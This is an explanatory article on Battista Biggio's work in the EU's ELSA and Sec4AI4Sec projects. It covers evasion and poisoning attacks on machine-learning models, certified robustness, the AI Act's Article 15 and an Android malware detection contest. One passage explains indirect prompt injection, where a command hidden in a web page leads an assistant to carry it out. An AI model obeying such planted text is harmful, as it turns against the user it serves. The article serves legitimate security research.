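# Battista Biggio's role in European research projects on secure and safe AI

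## Who Biggio is and what he did in the European projects

Battista Biggio is an Italian computer scientist at the University of Cagliari, in Sardinia. He studies how attackers can deceive or corrupt machine-learning models, which are programs that learn a task from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Between 2022 and 2026 he was Cagliari's principal investigator, responsible for the university's share of the work, in two projects funded by Horizon Europe, the European Union's research funding programme for 2021 to 2027. The larger project, ELSA (European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI), built a network of research groups. The smaller one, Sec4AI4Sec (Cybersecurity for AI-Augmented Systems), dealt with software that contains AI components.

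Battista Biggio has spent almost all of his career at the University of Cagliari, according to his personal web page, *Battista Biggio*. He received his doctorate there in 2010 and went on to be a postdoctoral fellow, assistant professor (2017), associate professor (2022) and full professor (2024), with a stay in Tübingen in 2011. He works in the university's Pattern Recognition and Applications Laboratory (PRALab). In 2015 he co-founded Pluribus One, a cybersecurity company that grew out of the laboratory, and he has managed its research and development since. The company was a partner in both European projects.

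Biggio is known largely for two early papers. In 2012 he, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov published *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, and in 2013 he and seven co-authors published *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. Poisoning and evasion are two different ways of attacking a model.

### Evasion, poisoning and threat models

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes a model's input to make the model err, but leaves the model itself unchanged. For example, a sticker on a stop sign can make a car's camera system mistake it for a speed limit sign. *AI Security and Safety*, a 2023 overview of PRALab's research by Demontis, Pintor, Biggio and colleagues, uses the same example. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example.

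In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes earlier, while the model is being trained. He might add mislabeled photographs of stop signs to the training data, so that the finished model misreads even unaltered stop signs.

Whether either attack is a serious worry depends on the threat model, an explicit statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In the sticker attack, for example, the attacker might want the car to miss the stop sign, know the model only from watching how such cars behave, and be able to cover a few square centimetres of the sign but not touch the camera or the software. Without such a statement, the word "robust" means very little, because a model that withstands every small sticker may still fail when a poster covers half the sign.

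Biggio's two papers treated attacks as optimisation problems. For evasion, let f(x) be the score that the model gives to "stop sign" for an image x. The attacker looks for a change δ, within the limits of the threat model, that minimises f(x + δ). The gradient of f shows how much a small change in each pixel would raise or lower the score, so the attacker can reduce the score step by step instead of guessing.

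Poisoning is harder to compute. The attacker wants training examples that make the trained model err as often as possible on new data, but training that model is itself an optimisation over those examples. To judge a change to one poisoned example, the attacker has to work out how the trained model would change in response. The 2012 paper did this for support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes by the boundary with the widest margin.

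Biggio and his laboratory describe these as the first gradient-based attacks of their kind, which is a narrower claim than being the first to attack machine learning. The poisoning paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, which gave it the Test of Time Award in 2022.

### How an EU project divides its work

A consortium of universities, institutes and companies carries out a grant of this kind. One member, the coordinator, runs the project and deals with the European Commission. The plan divides the work into numbered work packages (WPs), each with its own leader and tasks. The tasks produce deliverables, which are reports, datasets or tools that the consortium must submit to the Commission.

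According to CORDIS, the European Commission's public database of research projects, Task 1.1 in ELSA was part of work package 1 (WP1) and ended in deliverable D1.1, a report on technical robustness and safety. CORDIS also lists a later WP1 report on Tasks 1.2 to 1.5.

In a European research project, a principal investigator is responsible for one partner's part, a work-package leader for one block of work across several partners, and the coordinator for the whole project. Someone who writes a deliverable may hold none of these posts.

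### ELSA's structure and money

ELSA started on 1 September 2022 with 26 founding members. The CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, in Saarbrücken, coordinated it under the computer scientist Mario Fritz. It was one of the EU's "networks of excellence" in AI and built on ELLIS, an association of European machine-learning researchers. The grant was due to end in August 2025. In its report on the first eighteen months, the consortium argued for at least one more year, and in June 2025 CISPA announced that the Commission had agreed to a twelve-month extension (Engel 2025, press release, *European Research Network of Excellence “ELSA” Extended until August 2026*).

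The consortium's first periodic report, in CORDIS's *European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI*, covers six work packages:

- WP1, technical robustness: more reliable testing of models, certification, and ways to measure how uncertain a prediction is.
- WP2, privacy and collaborative learning, where several parties train a model together without pooling their data.
- WP3, human oversight of automated decisions, with legal scholars as well as engineers.
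- WP4, six use cases and a shared online platform for benchmarks, which opened in June 2023.
- WP5 and WP6, which the consortium reported on together: communication, calls for small companies, the research agenda and management.

The University of Cagliari's *ELSA Project* page names Biggio as principal investigator and gives the budget as €7,434,058.75. This is the whole consortium's budget, and Cagliari received a small part of it.

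CORDIS lists one coordinator, 18 participants and seven Swiss and British partners, which together make up the 26 founding members. The University of Cagliari is among the 18 as a "third party", an organisation that does part of the work without signing the grant agreement and follows the cost rules of the participant it is linked to. That participant was CINI, the Italian universities' consortium for computer science, in Rome. Milan, Genoa and the Polytechnic of Turin took part in the same way, but Pluribus One was a participant in its own right.

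The amounts come from Research.fi's *European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI*, the Finnish research portal's copy of the grant record:

| Organisation | Position in the grant | EU money | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISPA | Coordinator | €3,430,875 | 46.2% |
| CINI | Participant | €312,500 | 4.2% |
| University of Cagliari | Third party linked to CINI | €143,750 | 1.9% |
| Pluribus One | Participant | €81,250 | 1.1% |

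The amounts for all the partners add up to the full grant, so CINI's €312,500 does not include Cagliari's money. CINI and its four linked universities together had €818,750, or 11% of the grant. CISPA's share probably overstates what it spent on its own research. ELSA gave twelve start-ups and small companies about €60,000 each, and this money must have come out of one or more partners' shares, since those make up the whole grant. The portal's record still gives 2025 as the end year, while Cagliari's page gives August 2026, but both show the same total, so the extension seems to have added time but no money.

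### Biggio's documented part in ELSA

*Facing the Grand Challenges of Secure and Safe AI* (2023), ELSA's Strategic Research Agenda, sets out the network's principles and research problems. Its credits are the clearest evidence of Biggio's role, apart from his post as principal investigator. He was one of five editors, with Fritz, Plamen Angelov of Lancaster University, Antti Honkela of the University of Helsinki and Dimosthenis Karatzas of the Computer Vision Center near Barcelona. The editors are listed alphabetically, so Biggio's second place doesn't indicate how much he did. Four of the twelve listed contributors, including Biggio, were from Cagliari.

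ELSA (2023) published the agenda as deliverable D5.3 and built it on three earlier deliverables, one from each research work package. Biggio worked on two of these. He was a lead author of D1.1, with Ambra Demontis, Angelo Sotgiu and Maura Pintor. The agenda's credits list all four under Cagliari, but the laboratory's own 2023 overview lists Sotgiu under CINI, which illustrates how closely the two bodies overlap. Six others contributed to D1.1, including Fritz and Marta Kwiatkowska. Biggio was also a contributor to D3.1, on human oversight, but not a lead author.

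Biggio held the workshop on technical robustness and safety at ELSA's first general assembly in Sestri Levante in September 2023, as Jahke (2023) reported for CISPA in *First year anniversary*. He told Jahke that the discussion had covered recent work from Cagliari, Oxford, CISPA and Genoa.

The available sources don't establish whether Biggio led WP1. The consortium named no leader for it in its first periodic report or in the agenda's credits, and CISPA named none in its press releases on the network. One of those releases, *Successful year for ELSA network* (Theobald, 2024), introduces Biggio only as an "ELSA consortium member". The leadership of WP3 is clear. In the slide presentation *ELSA*, Angelov (2026) gives his own role as "WP3 Lead", and Lancaster University's *ELSA* page also lists Lancaster as the leader of that work package.

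Biggio may well have led WP1, but the evidence shows only that he worked in it and co-wrote its first report, D1.1. Angelov led WP3 and is the first lead author listed on its deliverable D3.1, but there is no reason to think that authorship is a guide to leadership. If it were, it would point to Demontis, who is listed first on D1.1, rather than to Biggio. The workshop is also weak evidence, because someone can hold a workshop on a topic without leading the work package.

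### Pluribus One's place in the two projects

Biggio was also connected to ELSA through Pluribus One, where he was co-founder and research manager. By design, each of ELSA's six use cases paired an academic partner with an industrial one, and ELLIS Freiburg's *What is ELSA?* lists CINI and Pluribus One as the pair for malware detection. Biggio's university took part through CINI, so he had a professional interest in both partners. That use case includes the malware-detection competition that his group ran.

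Biggio's ties to both the university and Pluribus One were public. CISPA's press releases mention his two roles in the same sentence, and the grant record lists the company's €81,250 separately. Because of these ties, when the Cagliari researchers and Pluribus One agree about a benchmark, their agreement carries less weight than that of two unconnected partners would.

Pluribus One was a separate partner in Sec4AI4Sec as well, as CORDIS's *Artificial intelligence meets cybersecurity* shows.

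### Sec4AI4Sec

Sec4AI4Sec ran from October 2023 to September 2026 with a budget of €4,283,037.50 for the whole consortium, according to the University of Cagliari's *Sec4AI4Sec Project* page, which again names Biggio as principal investigator. The University of Trento coordinated the project. Cagliari took part directly as a full beneficiary, not through a consortium like CINI. *The list of UniCa projects funded under the Horizon Europe Framework Programme* distinguishes this from the university's position as "affiliated entity" in ELSA.

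When Sec4AI4Sec began, the regional news site Sardegna Ieri Oggi Domani reported that PRALab, "led by" Biggio and Pintor, would be responsible for testing the robustness of AI models. This is the closest thing to a statement that Biggio had a leading role in the project, but it concerns a laboratory's task. The site mentioned no work package, and neither the university nor CORDIS names Biggio as the leader of one. "Led by" presumably refers to the project team, since Fabio Roli directed the laboratory in 2023. *Maura Pintor CV* describes Pintor's role in the project as "participation".

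### PRALab's longer record of EU projects

PRALab had taken part in EU-funded projects before these two. In *Cybersecurity and AI*, Pintor, Orrú and colleagues (2023) counted more than 25 projects that PRALab had won between 2012 and 2022, including eight EU projects, two of which it had coordinated. Demontis and colleagues counted seven EU projects for 2012 to 2020. ELSA, which began in 2022, may be the eighth. By either count, the EU had supplied about half of roughly €3 million in project funding.

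Demontis and colleagues describe four of the earlier projects, all on security in a broad sense:

- ILLBuster (2014–2016) looked for illegal content that malicious computer networks spread.
- CyberROAD (2014–2016) drew up a research roadmap on cybercrime and cyberterrorism.
- DOGANA (2015–2018) developed ways to assess how vulnerable organisations are to social engineering, where an attacker tricks people instead of breaking into machines.
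- LETS-CROWD (2017–2019) worked on methods for police forces to protect crowds at mass gatherings.

Biggio's own role in these four projects is unclear. PRALab's *Battista Biggio* (2023) page credits him with managing more than ten research projects but doesn't name them, and Demontis and colleagues don't specify individual roles. Pluribus One has itself taken part in EU projects. In *About Maura Pintor*, Pintor mentions working with the company in ALOHA and AssureMOSS, two projects under Horizon 2020, the programme before Horizon Europe.

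PRALab's turnover was about €400,000 in 2023. Cagliari's €143,750 from ELSA, spread over four years, comes to about €36,000 a year, or about 9% of that turnover even if PRALab received all of it. ELSA probably mattered to the group more for the network and the agenda than for the money.

Some grants for closely related research did not come from the EU. The Italian research ministry funded RexLearn (2020–2023), on reliable and explainable machine learning. Austrian federal ministries and the province of Upper Austria funded S3AI (2020–2023), on the security of shared AI systems. Biggio coordinated TrustML (2022–2024), a €52,777.78 project whose funder PRALab's *TrustML project* page abbreviates as FDS. TrustML is the only project here for which a source names him as coordinator.

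Another EU project, CoEvolution (101168560), began in November 2024 and runs to October 2027. The University of Cagliari is a beneficiary, and Biggio is its scientific contact. The university describes its task as developing defences that work during model training to counter evasion and poisoning.

With so many grants running at once, it is hard to say which of them produced a given result. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, by Biggio and seven colleagues, is listed as an ELSA contribution in Angelov's slides, a TrustML publication on PRALab's page, and a CoEvolution publication in CORDIS. Researchers often acknowledge several grants in one paper, and this is not improper, but adding up the three lists would count this paper three times.

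## How ELSA's research agenda defines robust AI

The Strategic Research Agenda that Biggio co-edited takes its idea of trustworthy AI from an expert group that the European Commission had set up years before ELSA. In its 2019 ethics guidelines, this group wanted AI to be lawful, ethical and robust. ELSA's editors repeat the group's seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
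- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- environmental and societal well-being
- accountability

ELSA organised its research around three "grand challenges". Two of them, "technical robustness and safety" and "human agency and oversight", take their names from this list of requirements. The third, on learning from many parties' data without exposing it, roughly matches the privacy requirement. The other four requirements have no grand challenge of their own, although transparency and fairness come up within the three.

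The guidelines describe technical robustness only loosely. The expert group asks for systems that "reliably behave as intended" and keep unexpected harm to a minimum (quoted in Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025, *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*). An engineer can't measure that, so much of the agenda is an attempt to turn it into problems that researchers can work on.

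The five editors share responsibility for the text as a whole, and D1.1's authors for the robustness chapter, which builds on their report.

### Worst cases instead of averages

Developers usually train a model to do well on average, but in an evasion attack the attacker looks for the worst case. A traffic-sign classifier may be right on 99.9% of ordinary photographs and still be easy to fool if adding a small sticker can make it misclassify almost any of them.

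ELSA's editors argue that the usual response to such attacks leads to an arms race. Someone publishes a defence that works against the known attacks, someone else breaks it, and any promise based on it no longer holds. The editors would rather rule out whole classes of attack permanently, which requires a threat model. They also call for a risk analysis, because absolute security is rarely achievable and effort should go to the threats that matter for the application.

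ELSA's research agenda sets a fairly strict order of preference for making AI robust. Researchers should seek a mathematical guarantee wherever one is possible. Where it isn't, or where it would reduce performance too much, they should test extensively and systematically, while recognizing that testing cannot cover every traffic situation. Redundancy and monitoring should then protect the larger system when the model fails.

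The weak point of this argument is that the preferred option is seldom available. The robustness chapter lists four research challenges: security testing, certifiable learning, uncertainty estimation, and the relations among robustness, privacy, explainability and fairness. Under certifiable learning, the chapter acknowledges that current methods do not scale to complex networks.

### What a certificate guarantees

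Certified robustness has an exact definition. A classifier f is robust at an input x, within a limit ε, if

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel.

A hypothetical classifier takes two-pixel images, with brightness x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, and labels an image "stop sign" whenever the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 3 is positive. The image (0.4, 0.7) has a score of 1, so its label is "stop sign". A change of size ε can move the score by at most 5ε, because √(3² + 4²) = 5. If ε is 0.1, the score cannot fall below 0.5, so the label is guaranteed to stay the same, and no one has to try any attacks to know this. If ε is 0.3, the guarantee fails, because darkening the pixels by 0.18 and 0.24, a change of exactly that size, lowers the score to −0.5.

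The 5 in this example is the classifier's Lipschitz constant, the most that its score can change per unit of change in the input. Deep networks have one too, but it is usually so large that the guarantee is useless. Fabio Brau, an assistant professor at Cagliari, described a way to avoid this at ELSA's 2025 general assembly. Designers can build a network from layers that each have a constant of 1, which keeps the whole network's constant at most 1. In the comparison Brau presented (*Certification of Adversarial Robustness*, 2025), the best network of this kind gave a correct and certified answer on 66% of inputs at one fixed value of ε. On the rest, the network was wrong or the certificate failed.

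A failed certificate doesn't prove that an attack exists, because the method may have underestimated how far the input is from the point where the network's answer changes. Exact methods avoid this mistake, but Brau cites a proof by Guy Katz and colleagues that complete verification is NP-hard for networks with ReLU units, a very common type. In practice, no known method can check every large network of this type in a reasonable time. Approximate methods are faster but certify fewer inputs. Statistical methods are faster still but can occasionally certify an input that isn't robust.

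### Why norm limits are too narrow

Even a perfect certificate would cover only changes of limited size, and this size has little to do with what a driver sees. If a shadow darkened every pixel of a 100 × 100 grey image by 0.1, a person would hardly notice. But the Euclidean norm of the change would be 10, a hundred times the limit of 0.1 in the example above, so the certificate wouldn't cover it.

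The robustness chapter of ELSA's research agenda calls for measures of "semantic robustness", which would treat a change in lighting or the movement of an object as a small change. It also calls for guarantees for models that learn from unlabelled data, and guarantees that hold when the data as a whole shifts, for example when a car moves to another country.

Brau makes a seemingly opposite complaint, that attacks with a small norm may exaggerate the threat, so that models are safer in the real world than in tests. Both complaints can be true, because a norm limit allows pixel-level changes that no one could make to a real road sign but excludes shadows and snow.

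### Testing where there is no guarantee

For most models in use, testing is the remaining option. The chapter proposes a "what-if analysis", in which developers first list the situations the system might meet, hostile or not, and then measure how well it performs in each. For example, if a classifier was trained on images of one city on sunny and rainy days, they should also test it on images of another city and of snow. Collecting such images takes time, and the chapter adds that it is hard even to tell whether a given input is unlike the training data or one that the model can classify reliably.

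To measure robustness to hostile inputs, the tester runs attacks and counts how many succeed. This tends to overestimate the model's robustness. If an attack fools a classifier on 30 of 100 images, a better attack might fool it on 90. An attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model, such as its search for a harmful change getting stuck. The authors warn that such failures are sometimes silent and create a false sense of security, and they report that ELSA had already produced debugging tools to detect them. Attacks are also hard to compare because researchers test them under different conditions. *AttackBench*, by Cinà, Rony and colleagues including Biggio, set out to address this problem.

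Tests can overestimate a classifier's robustness and certificates can underestimate it, so they are more useful together. If a sound method certifies the correct answer on 55 of 100 images, and the classifier withstands the best available attack on 70 with the same ε, the true number of robust answers is between 55 and 70. This is a good reason to combine formal and empirical methods, as ELSA's research agenda includes plans to do, but it works only for changes that someone can describe mathematically; for others, such as mud on a sign, only testing is available.

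### Uncertainty and conflicting aims

A model that can't be right about everything could at least indicate when its predictions are uncertain. The chapter's authors name two approaches. Bayesian methods treat the model's internal settings as uncertain, so they produce a range of predictions. Conformal prediction returns a set of answers, perhaps "stop or yield", that contains the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 95%. The authors worry mainly about how much computation these methods need. Another difficulty is that the standard 95% guarantee assumes new data resembles the data used to set it up, so it is weakest on unfamiliar inputs, where a warning would help most.

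The remaining research challenge concerns conflicts among the seven requirements. ELSA's editors state that robustness can be at odds with fairness, and privacy with both fairness and transparency. They want theoretical work on how much of each a system can have at once, partly so that lawmakers don't demand what no system can achieve. This is one of the more useful parts of the agenda, because readers of the expert group's list could easily assume that a developer need only meet all seven requirements.

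The editors are probably too confident when they write that more robustness or privacy will "in most cases necessarily" make a system worse at its main task. Nolte and colleagues describe an open dispute in which some researchers have found that accuracy drops when robustness rises, while others think a model can have both.

### MLTrustOps for a traffic-sign classifier

Robustness also depends on what happens before and after training. Companies commonly follow a routine called MLOps (machine learning operations), in which they prepare data, then train, package, validate, deploy and monitor a model. The routine includes no security or privacy tests. ELSA's editors propose to add them, and call the result MLTrustOps. For a classifier that reads traffic signs in a car, it might work like this:

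1. The developers collect the legal, ethical and practical requirements, analyse the threats, and turn both into measurable targets. One target might be that a sticker covering up to 5% of a stop sign changes the answer in no more than 1% of test images.
2. They clean the training photographs, looking for mislabeled or planted ones, and train the model to withstand attacks and unfamiliar conditions. Explanation methods can show them that the model has learned something silly, such as recognising stop signs by the junction behind them.
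3. They test the classifier alone, against stickers and snow, as programmers do in a unit test. Then they test it together with the camera, the map and the braking system, as in an integration test.
4. Once the cars are on the road, they monitor for attacks and for changes in the data, such as a new sign design. When errors rise, they go back to the earlier steps and test the new model again.

The editors also advise developers to scan the libraries behind their models for known vulnerabilities, since models are software. Because some failures are impossible to foresee, the editors recommend that the car have another source of information, such as a second sensor, to fall back on. Two years later, Brau similarly concluded that a stand-alone AI model may never make a critical system safe.

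MLTrustOps is a sensible plan, but in 2023 it was not yet a working method. The editors say that automated testing needs more research. Monitoring requires developers to notice unfamiliar inputs, which the robustness chapter treats as an unsolved problem. Setting the targets in the first step is the hardest part, because the cycle gives a carmaker no way to decide whether 1% is good enough.

### Language models, and what the agenda sets aside

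The agenda has a separate chapter on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its main technical point is that these models cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data. An attacker can hide a command in a web page, and an assistant that reads the page for a user may carry it out. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. This part is based on a paper whose authors included Fritz and Thorsten Holz of CISPA, but not Biggio.

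A threat model is as useful here as it is for road signs, because it shows that the user can be the victim as well as the attacker. Norm limits are less useful, because a hidden command can be several sentences long, while the recent text certificates Brau mentions cover only a small number of added, deleted or replaced characters. ELSA's editors review the available defences, including extra training, input filters and a second model as supervisor, and find none of them foolproof.

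ELSA's research agenda describes the debate about artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks) and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend) as deserving attention, but concentrates on "the imminent risks of the current technology". This choice limits what "robust" can mean. Under the formal definition, a model that pursued a harmful goal would count as robust if it kept doing so under every attack.

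A text about language models from August 2023 was bound to age quickly, but ELSA doesn't seem to have published a second version of its agenda. ELSA promised constant updates in its record of version 1.0, and the slides that Angelov presented in 2026 still list the agenda as "to be updated 2025".

### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, was still a proposal when ELSA published the agenda. The editors summarised the proposal's duties for high-risk systems, such as medical devices and recruitment software, under three headings: equality, transparency, and "robustness, safety, and security". The third covered both unexpected inputs and deliberate attacks.

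The adopted AI Act, in force since August 2024, treats robustness separately from protection against attacks. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk systems need an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle. Paragraph 4 covers robustness, which concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Paragraph 5 covers attacks as part of cybersecurity, including data poisoning, adversarial examples and model evasion. Under the Act, snow on a stop sign is a robustness problem and a misleading sticker is a cybersecurity problem, while ELSA classed both as robustness problems.

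Nolte and colleagues trace the split to the Commission's first draft in 2021, two years before ELSA's agenda, so lawmakers were not departing from ELSA's usage. ELSA's editors kept the older vocabulary of the expert group's 2019 guidelines, which counted resistance to attack as part of technical robustness.

The wording also makes the two duties unequal. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to faults, but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues read this as a slightly lower standard for attacks, perhaps because a provider has less control over what outsiders do. The agenda emphasizes attacks over faults, since its whole argument starts from the attacker.

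In other respects the two texts fit together well. Article 15 requires consistent performance over the lifecycle, which calls for something like MLTrustOps, and it accepts backup plans as a route to robustness, much as the editors recommend redundancy. Both texts also allow for some remaining risk. But Article 15 applies to whole systems, while researchers mostly test models, and ELSA's robustness chapter acknowledges that testers usually examine the AI component by itself.

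Article 15 does not set a value for ε, list approved attacks or require a minimum score. Technical standards are supposed to supply such details, but the European standards bodies missed the Commission's deadline of the end of April 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, cites the delay as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The National Law Review reported that the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, in areas such as employment and credit, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, Article 15 applies from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. The first of these duties were originally due to begin in ELSA's final month, but now begin fifteen months after its funding ended.

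### ELSA's contacts with the AI Office

Engel reported in 2025 that ELSA's researchers had been advising the EU AI Office, the Commission body that oversees much of the AI Act. Angelov lists a talk and a panel at the Office's workshops on general-purpose models, and an expert study on Article 50, which deals with transparency. The panel was about "loss of control", so at least some of ELSA's members returned to the wider debate that the agenda had set aside.

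None of these contacts concerned Article 15, and Angelov doesn't connect Biggio with any of them. Nolte and two colleagues cite the 2013 paper by Biggio and colleagues to explain what the AI Act means by model evasion, but their citation isn't evidence that lawmakers had read the paper. Lancaster University's *Lancaster research benefits from extension to European AI centre of excellence* instead describes the law influencing ELSA, presenting the network's extra year as partly a reaction to the Act.

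## The ELSA competition on detecting Android malware

ELSA's cybersecurity use case concerned malicious Android apps. Biggio, Sotgiu, Pintor and Demontis turned it into a public contest, the Robust Android Malware Detection Competition. It took place at the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) in Denmark from 9 to 11 April 2025, according to ELLIS's *ELSA Robust Android Malware Detection Competition*.

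Machine learning is useful as a first filter against malware because it can recognise malicious apps that no one has seen before. On the competition's website, Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues name two weaknesses of such detectors. Attackers can evade them by slightly changing an app, and the detectors become less accurate because of temporal drift, as ordinary and malicious apps gradually move away from the data the detectors learned from.

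The competition tested for both weaknesses, so its results can help show whether a detector hardened against deliberate changes also stays accurate over time. Hardening might help because it makes a detector rely less on a few fragile clues, but it might hurt if those clues are useful as long as no one tampers with them.

### Data, tracks and scores

Participants trained their detectors on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019. The test apps dated from January 2020 to June 2022. ELSA labelled all the apps using VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs. An app counted as benign if no program flagged it and as malicious if at least ten did. ELSA left out apps with one to nine detections, so the test contains few borderline cases. Detectors could inspect an app's files but not run the app, and the rules banned lists of known good or bad apps.

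There were three tracks:

- **Changes to the feature vector.** A detector receives each app as a long list of ones and zeros, its feature vector. The attacker edits this list directly, and the score is the share of 1,250 malicious apps that the detector still finds after up to 100 edits. Results for 50 and 25 edits break ties.
- **Changes to the app.** The attacker edits the app file itself and must keep it working. The score is again the share of malicious apps that the detector finds.
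- **Temporal drift.** There is no attacker. The score measures how well the detector does on later and later apps.

The first two tracks allowed a detector to wrongly flag at most 1% of benign apps, or 50 of the 5,000 in the test. Without this limit, a detector could have won by flagging everything. Both attacks were automated searches that tried many combinations of changes and kept those that made the detector rate the app as less malicious.

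The drift track uses the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of malicious apps found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, a detector that finds 60 of 100 malicious apps and raises 15 false alarms has a precision of 60/75 = 0.8, a recall of 0.6 and an F1 score of 0.69. Each detector had four F1 scores, one for each of four test sets in order of time. The Area Under Time (AUT), a measure that Feargus Pendlebury and colleagues introduced in 2019, turns them into one number. If the four scores are a, b, c and d, the usual formula is

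AUT = (a/2 + b + c + d/2) / 3

ELSA's rules specify 12,500 apps per half-year, but *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025), the winning team's paper, lists four test sets of 25,000 apps each. Both figures can be right if each test set covers a year and shares six months with the next, which fits the dates in the paper (2020, 2020–2021, 2021 and 2021–2022). The track would then be a fairly gentle test of drift, because the apps from early 2022, which are furthest from the training data, would appear only in the last test set and make up about a twelfth of the final score.

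### The five detectors

DREBIN, which Daniel Arp and colleagues published in 2014, is the best-known detector of this kind and was one of the organisers' two baselines. It checks an app for about 1.46 million features, such as the permissions the app requests, the names of its components and the web addresses in its code. It is a linear support vector machine, so it gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights of those present.

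If a few features have most of the weight, an attacker needs to change only those. SecSVM, the other baseline, is a version of DREBIN that spreads the weights more evenly. SVM-CB also changes DREBIN's weights, but it does so to address drift, by limiting the weight of features whose usefulness varies over time. C-PCT is a neural network designed for regular updates. Each new version is trained to match the previous one wherever the previous one was right.

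DeepTrust, by Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute near Barcelona, won the feature-vector track. It combines two neural networks, both trained adversarially, that is, on deliberately altered examples as well as ordinary ones.

### Results under attack

The attack columns in this table give the number of malicious apps found, out of 1,250. The last column gives the AUT in the drift track.

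| Detector | No attack | 25 features changed | 50 features changed | 100 features changed | App itself changed | Drift (AUT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 979 | 541 | 423 | 249 | 971 (unofficial) | 0.782 |
| SecSVM | 942 | 187 | 133 | 68 | 146 | 0.771 |
| SVM-CB | 942 | 52 | 41 | 29 | 61 | 0.760 |
| C-PCT | 745 | 57 | 15 | 3 | 448 | 0.616 |
| DREBIN | 966 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 47 | 0.793 |

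Without an attack, DREBIN found 966 malicious apps, more than SecSVM and only 13 fewer than DeepTrust. DREBIN found six after 25 changes and none after 100. DeepTrust, the winner, still found 249 after 100 changes, compared with 68 for SecSVM, but it missed four out of five malicious apps.

DeepTrust also used nearly all the false alarms the rules allowed. It flagged 49 benign apps, while SecSVM flagged 22 and DREBIN 18. SecSVM could have found somewhat more malware by raising more alarms, though probably not enough to match DeepTrust.

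When the attacker changed the apps themselves, DREBIN detected 3.8% of the modified apps, SecSVM 11.7%, C-PCT 35.8% and DeepTrust 77.7%. DeepTrust was not an official entry in this track, and its figure comes from its own developers. They give its lead over C-PCT as both 217% and 117%. DeepTrust detected 971 apps, 2.17 times as many as C-PCT's 448, so 117% is correct.

Whether C-PCT or SecSVM was more robust depended on the attack. SecSVM did better against changes to the feature vector (68 apps to 3), and C-PCT did better against changes to the app (448 to 146).

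It is also hard to know how many of the altered apps would have worked on a phone. The competition's attack kept only changes that it could apply without build errors, but an app that builds may still crash or no longer do any harm. The competition may therefore have counted some broken apps as successful evasions. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi et al., 2026), which Sotgiu and Biggio co-wrote, argues that earlier studies overstated the success of such attacks because they barely checked whether the altered apps still behaved as intended. Its own method compares what an app does before and after the changes, and still evades detectors at a high rate.

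### Results over time

In the drift track, where no one attacked the detectors, DREBIN came first with 0.793, ahead of DeepTrust with 0.782 and SecSVM with 0.771. DREBIN had the worst result of the detectors against attacks that changed 100 features. The F1 scores reported for published detectors are typically around 95%, according to Tegegn and Rubin (2026), so even DREBIN's result in the drift track is modest.

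*Data Drift in Android Malware Detection* (Minnei, Eddoubi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier Cagliari study of the same data, suggests why DREBIN did so well in one track and so badly in the other. It compared apps from the first quarter of 2020 with the training data. Developers freely choose the names of activities (an app's screens), and about 60% of these names were new, as were 34% of the web addresses. None of the Android system calls that DREBIN tracks, which Google defines, were new.

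The names change fast, but when Minnei and colleagues dropped the names of activities and three other kinds of component, the detector found fewer malicious apps in every later quarter. Precision stayed about the same. They attribute the result to malware authors often reusing parts of older malware, so that a familiar name remains a good clue. An entry called "DREBIN with features selection" scored only 0.687 in the drift track, which fits this finding if it dropped similar features.

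Names are also among the easiest things for an attacker to change. DREBIN can rely on them fully, which probably helps it over time and leaves it defenceless under attack. SecSVM and SVM-CB limit how much a detector can rely on any such clue, and both did slightly worse than DREBIN in the drift track. This is disappointing for SVM-CB, which its developers designed to cope with drift. C-PCT's low score is weaker evidence against its method, which is meant for models that receive updates, because the competition allowed only one round of training data.

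DeepTrust, SecSVM, SVM-CB and C-PCT rank in that order both in the drift track and under 100 feature changes. The apparent conflict between withstanding drift and withstanding feature changes depends only on DREBIN, which leads DeepTrust in the drift track by just 0.011. These results therefore do not justify concluding that hardening makes detectors age faster.

### How much DeepTrust's win shows

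The competition had few entries. Apart from the two baselines, the feature-vector track had only DeepTrust, C-PCT and two almost identical settings of SVM-CB. SecSVM, SVM-CB and C-PCT all come from papers that Biggio co-wrote, so DeepTrust was the only new method from outside his circle of co-authors. However, the organisers did not design the contest so that their own methods were certain to win.

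A larger problem is that each of the first two tracks used a single fixed attack, so the scores may be too high. DeepTrust's design makes this a particular concern. It works roughly as follows:

1. If the first network gives an app a score of at least 0.78, DeepTrust flags it as malicious.
2. If not, and the second network gives it at least 0.5, DeepTrust flags it on the strength of that score.
3. If neither applies, DeepTrust goes back to the first network's score and flags the app if it is at least 0.5. An additional check for unusual apps can lead it to accept the second network's "benign" answer instead.

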